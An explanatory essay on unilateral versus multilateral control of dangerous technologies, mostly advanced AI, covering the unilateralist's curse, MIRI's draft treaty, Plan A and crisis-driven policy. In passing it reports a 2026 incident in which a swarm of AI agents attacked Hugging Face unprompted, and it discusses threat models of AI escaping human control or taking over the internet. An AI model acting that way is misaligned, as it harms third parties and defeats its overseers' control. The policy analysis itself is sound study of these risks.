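# Unilateral and multilateral control of dangerous technologies, and whether control arrives gradually or suddenly

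## What it means to control a dangerous technology, and how control can arrive

Some technologies can do harm far beyond the country that builds them. Examples include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, in the view of many researchers, advanced artificial intelligence. Controlling such a technology means having the power to decide whether anyone may build or use it, who may, and how fast, and to enforce that decision. A government that bans a technology it cannot detect has very little control over it.

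Control is *unilateral* when one state or company exercises it without others' agreement, and *multilateral* when several states agree on rules or institutions and apply them to themselves. An agreement between two parties is *bilateral*.

Companies belong in the definition because, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a small number of private firms make many of the important decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time, including unreleased ones). These firms choose what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, key inputs and the firms themselves, so a company's control probably lasts only as long as its home government tolerates it.

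One actor can release a dangerous technology much more easily than it can control one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting. Austin needed nobody's consent to introduce them, but neither he nor anyone else could remove them afterwards.

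### Gradual or sudden

A technology's capabilities, its effects on the world, and the rules that govern it can change at different speeds, so whether change is gradual or sudden is a separate question for each.

A capability can appear suddenly while its effects take decades. Scientists learned how to make a polio vaccine in the 1950s, yet the campaign to eradicate the disease was still unfinished when the economist Scott Barrett described it in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Effects can also be sudden after a slow build-up. International travel and trade grew over generations, and then SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread around the world within weeks. Rules can also come quickly when the harm is slow. Chlorofluorocarbons thinned the ozone layer over decades, and Chesterman counts the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty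 that phases them out, as a case of swift action. Climate change is also slow, and the scientific consensus on it is fairly clear, but the rules have lagged.

SARS also illustrates *visibility*, which is how soon and how reliably outsiders can learn what a project can do or what has happened. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and the international health regulations of the time required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

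Combine who controls with how fast control arrives and there are four cases, which would look quite different from outside.

In the usual AI scenario for sudden control by one state or company, a system good enough to do AI research speeds up the development of its successors until the project reaches *superintelligence*, AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This might give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on all rivals. Outsiders would probably see signs of the project beforehand, since big data centres and chip orders are hard to hide. But they might not learn what the system could do until its owner used it, and by then the owner would hardly need their consent. The owner would also decide how quickly the effects came.

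The same actor could gain control gradually, through export controls, licences, takeovers and terms of access. Outsiders would see most of these steps as they happened, because a restriction only binds people who know about it. But they could easily miss that the steps added up to control, because no single licence or takeover would look decisive.

Sudden multilateral control would most plausibly follow a *warning shot*, a harmful event that reveals a danger but still leaves a chance to respond. Such an event may open a *policy window*, a short period in which a major change of rules becomes politically possible. Outsiders would see the harm first and the rules soon after. Before the event they would see little, because nobody had yet agreed to show them anything, and the technology would have spread as fast as its builders chose.

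Multilateral control built in steps ought to give outsiders the earliest and steadiest view, since it needs *verification*, the means of checking that parties comply. It can also slow the technology's effects if the steps keep pace with the technology. But inspectors tend to look for what the last agreement named, and the agreement in force when SARS emerged named only three diseases. A party may also attempt *breakout*, a rapid move, secret or open, past the agreed limits. The steps don't have to form a single system. They may instead produce what scholars call a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body in charge.

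### The Collingridge dilemma

Whoever controls a dangerous technology has to decide when to act, and David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* explains why that is hard. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they lack that knowledge. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know about the harms, they have lost much of their ability to change the technology.

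Late control is difficult largely because of how people respond to a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, while groups with an interest in its continued use form and obstruct control. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early and too late: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

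Controlling a technology after people have come to rely on it is much harder in some cases than in others, depending on what they have to give up. Industry already relied on chlorofluorocarbons when states agreed to eliminate them, and the phase-out worked. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that those chemicals had effective and relatively cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive.

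It also depends on speed. If capabilities grow gradually, there may be a period when evidence has accumulated and opposing interests can still be overcome. A sudden jump could eliminate that period. One way around the problem is to prepare the means of control before agreeing on the need for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. States could build it without halting anything yet and without agreeing on the risk. This would avoid part of the dilemma, but the machinery would itself be expensive and intrusive, and it would need support early on.

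### When one actor is enough

Barrett's work on global public goods provides a test for whether a problem needs everyone's cooperation. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A state can tax its people to pay for such goods, but nobody can tax countries, so each country has a reason to let the others pay. How serious this problem is depends on how the countries' contributions combine.

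Some problems need only a single best effort. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short essay by Barrett in Resources, gives the example of an asteroid on course to destroy humanity. One country could deflect it, and would find this worthwhile even if no other country contributed. More generally, let $B_1$ be the benefit to the country that gains most and $C$ the cost of the whole job. If $B_1 > C$, some country will probably act. If $C$ is larger than $B_1$ but smaller than all countries' benefits added together, the job is still worth doing, but countries have to coordinate their contributions.

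Other problems, of which climate change is the standard example, depend on the sum of countries' efforts. When Barrett wrote the essay, even the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of climate change. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets a fraction of the benefit, and some of its industry may move abroad and pollute there instead.

For other problems, success depends on the weakest link. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease could still be with us. Eradication nearly failed even though, by the figures Barrett cites in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, it cost about $100 million in outside assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

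The number of parties also affects how easily a deal can be enforced. When two countries share a problem, each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. With many parties, abandoning the deal to punish one defector mostly hurts the countries doing the punishing. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after the United States declined to ratify it. This is a reason to expect bilateral deals to be easier to enforce than global ones, although a bilateral deal doesn't restrain countries outside it.

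A dangerous technology can pose several kinds of problem at once. Barrett's book adds a category of mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by *not* doing something, such as spreading nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016), a blog on the future of AI, applies his scheme to superintelligence. It classes the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, and refraining from seizing its benefits for one country as mutual restraint.

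Much of the disagreement about AI starts with whether the main task is to build one safe system before anybody builds an unsafe one, or to keep everybody from building an unsafe one. A single competent actor may be enough for the first task, but a single holdout can ruin the second, much as one neglected outbreak could have ruined smallpox eradication. Advocates of unilateral control reply that if one actor is strong enough to stop all the others, restraint again depends on a single best effort. Whether any actor could be that strong is an empirical question.

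### The unilateralist's curse

Where any one of several actors can go ahead alone, good intentions do not protect the group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Say that $n$ actors each decide independently whether to do something harmful that they may mistake for something good, and each goes ahead with probability $p$. The chance that all of them hold back is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one acts is

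$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of ten actors independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With twenty actors, it is about 64%. No actor in this example is reckless, but the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

In the paper, $p$ comes from errors of judgment. Each actor estimates the initiative's value with a normally distributed error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, and with four actors the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

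With five such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. If only one of them makes the decision, the chance falls to 16%, which is that actor's own chance of error. If the five hold a binding majority vote, it falls to about 3%. The curse is therefore a good argument against letting each actor decide alone, but a weaker argument for a single controller, because a vote works better when one is possible and the losers respect it.

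A multilateral treaty that needs unanimity replaces the risk of rash action with the risk of inaction. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the same logic applies in reverse when any one party can spoil an initiative, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If five states must all consent to a measure that is truly good by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%.

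This argument assumes that the actors' errors are independent, that one actor's move is sufficient, that everyone cares about the common good, and that each actor takes its own estimate at face value. If the errors aren't independent, the effect shrinks, because ten laboratories that read the same papers and make the same mistakes are closer to one actor than to ten. If some actors don't care about the common good, the problem probably gets worse, because an actor who profits privately will go ahead at a lower estimate of the common benefit. Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can demand stronger evidence before they move, and the post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects agents regardless of how they reason.

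Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose peers would have voted to stop them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses this objection, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it against their own argument, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. They answer that successes may be better remembered than failures, and that strong deference to authority in the past may have offset the curse. Neither answer is conclusive, but a good average record is not much comfort when a technology's worst outcome is irreversible.

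### Four scenarios for AI

Barnett and Scher divide the possible geopolitical responses to advanced AI into four scenarios and rate each on four risks. In their table, "loss of control" means AI systems escape human direction, and "bad lock-in" means harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Who controls | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
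|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States jointly, able to stop dangerous projects everywhere | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government, racing for a lead it can enforce on others | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Mostly the companies, with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | No one; rivals hold each other back by threats | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

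The scenarios require different amounts of visibility. A halt depends on monitoring that the parties have agreed to. Under Threat of Sabotage, which resembles the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, states must be able to see into each other's projects without permission, and early enough to interfere. Security must therefore keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in, which is difficult to arrange. A national project, by contrast, must hide its work from rivals.

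Barnett and Scher favour the halt and call the other three scenarios reckless. Their ratings rely on the belief that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who thinks it would be easier to control would give the National Project a lower risk of loss of control, though not obviously a lower risk of war. Barnett and Scher also say that the scenarios are illustrative and that the real outcome will probably be a mix of them.

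The division is based mainly on who controls the technology, and it leaves fairly open how quickly control arrives. States might build an off switch over many years or in the months after a disaster. Some people expect multilateral control to grow in steps, and others expect it only after a crisis. A third group looks to one leading state, whose rivals may try to sabotage it, and a fourth doubts that there will be any single moment of control. Much of their dispute is about facts. If no country can get far ahead of the rest, the case for a single controller fails, regardless of whether treaties would work. If a secret breach would go unnoticed until too late, the case for treaties is weak. If the dangers stay hidden until they are irreversible, no crisis will come in time to prompt control.

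## The case for multilateral control built in steps

Governments rarely hand a new world body power over a valuable technology all at once, but they may agree first to exchange information about it, then to warn each other before doing something dangerous, and later to accept limits. People who expect or want shared control of AI to grow this way argue that each step makes the next one easier. Inspectors learn their work, officials get to know their counterparts, and a government that has already declared its data centres gives up less by letting others count the chips inside. Governments can also take the first steps before they agree on how dangerous AI is, because they give up little by doing so.

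Human rights norms grew partly like this. Chesterman notes that their promoters deliberately started with shallow commitments that many states would join. He therefore thinks it isn't necessarily bad that most global AI norms are still non-binding. The precedent is less encouraging about speed, since human rights norms took much of the twentieth century to emerge.

### Overlapping institutions

Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes the institutional argument for this route. Maas treats the existing rules and forums as a regime complex and looks for ways to make it effective, resilient and coherent, rather than proposing a world AI agency. When several bodies work on one problem, they can try different rules and learn from each other's results. A varied set of institutions also suits a world whose major powers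 disagree about a great deal. States would have to found a single agency, and when UN members discussed the matter at a 2024 summit, they did not want anything so ambitious and lacked the money for it.

Maas also wants rules that will still work as AI changes. He is sceptical of bans on particular techniques, because most techniques have both harmless and harmful uses. Bans on specific uses have a better record, and one on AI in nuclear command seems to be gaining support. He proposes focusing on what AI systems can do. He also describes how small groups of like-minded experts can agree on a norm for military AI before states build institutions around it, although this may fragment the regime further.

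Chesterman finds this a very optimistic reading at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest. Institutions can only learn from each other's rules if states take part, and the UN estimated in 2024 that a hundred states belonged to none of the seven most important AI initiatives. The argument gives good reasons to think that overlapping bodies will adapt, but much weaker reasons to think that they'll ever adopt a binding limit that a powerful state dislikes.

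### Borrowed models

Many proposals for AI institutions copy older institutions, and the popular models serve quite different purposes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a shared account of what scientists know. An AI version would do the same for capabilities and risks, and joining it would commit a state to very little. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI proposals based on it keep the inspectors but usually have them count specialised chips instead of uranium. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a model for building the technology jointly and sharing the costs and results.

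William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar model a joint AI project on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built a global satellite communications system from 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States could lead without owning everything. The founders began with interim terms, and the permanent terms that replaced them in 1973 ended the American majority. Intelsat therefore appeals to people who want a leading power to join first and share more control later. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system, which is a bad sign for an AI project that needs China to join.

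### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty by members of the MIRI team behind the "Off Switch" agenda. The treaty shows what such a switch might look like in law.

It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or calculations, that a training run takes. No run may use more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The maximum is low enough that two openly released models of 2025 exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the maximum, and gpt-oss-120B took roughly five times. People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to train new ones with less computation.

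Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit, while 100,000 of the chips would need less than three hours.

The most controversial part is a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years ($3^{4.2} \approx 100$), and its makers could then train it without monitoring.

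The treaty aims for worldwide membership, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would amend the treaty by consensus. A technical body could adjust definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–China pause.

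*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, assumes that a rival starting six months behind would take twelve months to catch up if the leader paused. Gan reasons that the rival learns much of what it knows from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops. But he takes the twelve-month figure from another group's scenario, and even twelve months is a short time.

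Members would normally answer a violation with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. These must be necessary and proportionate, may not be used to conquer territory or change a regime, and must stop when the threat ends. The state that acts must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to treat a qualifying action as aggression, and the Council reviews it. This would put the threat of sabotage under agreed rules, although the review might not be very impartial. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre under the original Council, the two countries would review the strike themselves.

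A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face Protective Actions if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

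An appendix describes one way to get there, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and research verification.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
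3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how the other side uses its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on the economic and political dangers.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The stages have no dates. Nobody has to slow down in the first two, the third mostly prepares for limits, and nearly all the sacrifice comes in the fourth. The preparation is therefore gradual, but the rules still change rather suddenly. Even then, authorities would register clusters in phases, starting with the largest on the first day, followed by those of about 1,000 chips by day 10, those of about 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters in the second year.

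### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different route, "Plan A", as a year-by-year scenario. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the AI race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation, but the group also intends the scenario to predict what would happen if governments adopted it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026).

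The phases below follow a Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models. Existing models stay in use. |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances no further than the level of top human experts. By 2035 it does about 85% of labour, and the economy grows by about 100% a year. |
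| 2035–2039 | The cap stays in place while researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that they have succeeded. |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the cap, and AI systems help to check their successors on the way to superintelligence. |

Plan A therefore starts as a bilateral deal and quickly becomes multilateral. It slows the technology but also spreads it, because dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Like the MIRI treaty, Plan A ultimately depends on a threat. The AI Futures Project calls it "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's AI hardware.

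The MIRI treaty bans the most dangerous kind of AI research, while Plan A makes all AI research public so that every country can see what the others are doing. Publishing research makes breakthroughs harder to hide, but it also makes them available to anyone running a secret project. Which approach is safer depends on whether governments could find a secret project large enough to use those breakthroughs.

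They also disagree about how long a halt should last. MIRI's treaty has no end date, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Plan A's supporters think that a permanent halt would eventually collapse and that secret projects gain more time the longer a halt lasts, so they would rather use a limited delay well.

### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the much milder proposal that companies improve their models more slowly without halting training. One reason he gives is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

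Amodei also has an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, so he believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His answer works only if there is a period when models show this behaviour but can't yet cause a catastrophe, and if people can tell that they're in it.

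His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
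- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the last step would bring a rival power under shared rules, and Amodei attaches conditions to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates the last step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His plan therefore starts unilaterally, becomes multilateral among allies, and only tentatively extends to China.

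This mixture may undermine itself, because a country that a coalition is trying to keep behind has little reason to open its data centres to that coalition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. In reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute argues that governance has to extend beyond the democracies. It proposes a UN process on verification before the next big leap in capability, and eventually a body with wider legitimacy that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

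Gan's model gives another reason to extend control beyond the allies. In the model, a domestic cap on monthly risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one worldwide. The cap slows the leader late in the process, which lets the rival catch up when both have highly capable systems. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the rival keeps racing.

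### Slower, announced and open to inspection

If this route worked, AI's effects would arrive more slowly and with more warning. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, as saying that development would take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Under the second stage of MIRI's route, other governments would know about big training runs in advance. Plan A's research transparency would let outsiders follow the work, and Amodei's evaluators could report incidents from inside the companies.

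Slowing the growth of AI capabilities needn't make their effects small. In Plan A's scenario, the economy doubles in a year while AI is capped, and most human labour has already lost its economic role. Semafor's *View* argues that even if frontier development stopped now, existing capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth once there were enough data centres. The plans would therefore give people more warning of what AI can do and more time to respond, but the change would still be very large.

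The delay has drawbacks too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has reason to want a shorter delay than they do.

### Whether the steps can keep up

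One serious objection is that the technology may arrive before the steps are complete. Chesterman raises this objection to the slow growth of norms that Maas describes, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the plans themselves. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and in its scenario the deal comes a year before AI research would have become fully automated. The group says that governments act "only in the nick of time".

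Scher and colleagues also give good reasons not to wait. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. While governments wait, chips spread and states may start building secret facilities. These reasons support an early halt and count against spending years on declarations and confidential reports first.

They reply that the early steps prepare for the later ones. A government that has tracked chips and tested inspection methods can adopt a limit much faster when it decides to. Amodei adds that his steps needn't happen strictly in order, and that companies should set voluntary standards while legislatures work. The argument is persuasive about preparation but less so about introducing the limit itself gradually, since the limit may have to arrive all at once however well prepared everyone is.

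Signing an agreement doesn't end the time pressure either. In Gan's model two countries pause their capabilities but keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. A country that cheats can therefore reach the frozen frontier sooner and sooner. Let $W(t)$ be the number of months the trailing country would need to catch up, $t$ months into the pause. Then

$$W(0)=12, \qquad W(24)=5.74.$$

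As $W$ shrinks, each side has less time to respond if the other cheats, so deterring cheating requires more monitoring. Once $W$ falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. This happens after 18.9 months, whereas Plan A's pause at expert level is supposed to last about five years.

In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months. A verified commitment by both sides to matching safety research extends it to 25.5 months, even if monitoring costs the same. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. The exact durations are unreliable, because Gan assumes many of the inputs and takes others from the AI Futures Project's own example. But the time to respond shrinks in the model because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

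### Who would build it

Chesterman's main objection to Maas is to the word "we", which he counts more than 400 times in the book, often meaning whoever ought to govern AI. He finds no mention of an architect. The states and companies that could build a system of AI governance may have little incentive to use their power for a common purpose.

States can also reverse controls they have adopted, which is a problem for a theory in which steps accumulate. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain advanced AI models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

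MIRI and the AI Futures Project say the American and Chinese governments should build their systems. Those governments clearly have much of the necessary power, but it is doubtful that they have the motive. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but argued that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Since then, the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly supported a slower pace. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins."

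The companies' motives are also open to question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead can benefit when everyone slows down. Outside evaluators and legislation would reduce this problem, as long as the companies don't choose the evaluators or write the laws.

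Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would produce a more compelling plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, gives Washington a more self-interested motive. In its account, the government realises that it can't control AI while the race continues, and that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, so a deal becomes the only way to regain control. The government would take the first step only after being convinced by a series of "Mythos moments", scares named after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that raised fears about cybersecurity in 2026.

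## The case that multilateral control comes only after a crisis

In Plan A, nobody negotiates until a series of scares has persuaded Washington. Some people go further and think governments won't accept any binding limit on AI until something has gone badly wrong. They don't count summits and declarations as control. They expect states to do very little for years, until a disaster happens, and then either agree on serious rules quickly or miss the chance.

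### Why policy might move in jumps

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda through three mostly independent "streams". In the problem stream, a disaster or a striking statistic convinces officials that something is wrong. In the solution stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and it closes when attention moves on or the politics change.

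Kingdon's model predicts that evidence of a danger can pile up for years with no effect if nobody has a workable proposal or the politics are unfavorable, whereas a gradualist would expect better evidence to bring steadily stronger rules. The model also predicts that governments will turn to existing proposals, even ones that fit the new problem badly. If reformers miss a policy window, the next one may be many years away.

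Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a related theory, *punctuated equilibrium*, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Politicians can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to specialists and interest groups, who tend to like existing arrangements and can resist modest pressure to change them. When an issue attracts wide attention, new people and institutions take it up, and the changes reinforce each other.

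Suppose the pressure to regulate AI grows by one unit a year and opponents can block anything weaker than ten units. Nothing happens for nine years, and then a large change arrives all at once. A disaster could add several units in a day. Punctuated equilibrium predicts that medium-sized steps are rare, whereas a gradualist would expect many of them. It also predicts that it's hard to tell from a run of small steps when a large one will come, and that the rules made in a burst of change will stay in place, along with their mistakes, for a long time.

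Both theories came from studies of American politics. Resistance to change is probably greater between countries, since no world legislature can outvote a reluctant power. But neither theory requires a disaster. Kingdon's windows can open when a new government takes office, and Baumgartner and Jones's bursts can start when people begin to describe an old issue differently. So the theories are better support for the idea that policy changes in jumps than for the idea that only a crisis can cause one.

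### Chatham House's deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument about crises to AI. The paper, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, says that the current deadlock comes from the main players' interests, so better summits won't end it. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Most other countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules.

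International bodies are in a weak position to change this. They have little power to enforce anything, and UN negotiations by consensus tend to produce whatever the least willing member will accept. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts, and the companies conduct most of the technical tests that might settle those disagreements.

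Some of these barriers look less permanent than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. Washington's dislike of regulation is partly the preference of one administration, and they themselves expect political attention to AI to grow within 24 months. A crisis would also leave some barriers in place. It could make leaders care much more about AI, but it wouldn't give the UN enforcement powers or restore agreement about facts.

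### Two crises that produced rules

The fastest example is Chernobyl, which the paper discusses only briefly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, IAEA member states adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other sets out how states ask for and provide help. The notification convention came into force on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion.

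The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The conventions gave countries a right to be told about accidents, but they don't limit what anyone may build or run. Shared rules on preventing accidents at nuclear power plants came only in 1994, eight years after the crisis, with the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

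The 2007–08 financial crisis is one of three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues examine closely, using published research and interviews with crisis experts. They chose cases that differed in global impact, how much countries' outcomes depended on one another, and the kind of response. They call the response to the financial crisis "interventionist" because central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks and restart lending.

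The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the following April the leaders of the G20 group of large economies turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board. By December 2010 regulators had published Basel III, standards that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Regulators also began to score the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Most major financial centres have written the Basel standards into their own rules, even though the standards aren't a treaty.

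Wilkinson and colleagues give four reasons for this result. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once. Experts understood how the failure of one bank spread to others. Institutions that could act already existed, and emergency powers let them get past the usual vetoes. Poorer countries had little influence on the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

### WannaCry and COVID-19

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led mostly to national changes. The ransomware, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a web domain.

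Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the attack also clarified which targets states should leave alone, such as hospitals, but concede that it produced very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. Even that clarification was modest, since UN experts had begun to develop the relevant norms by 2015. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones. They draw nearly the opposite lesson from the financial crisis, that a shock to all the major powers offers the best prospects for coordination, and three cases are too few to show which is right.

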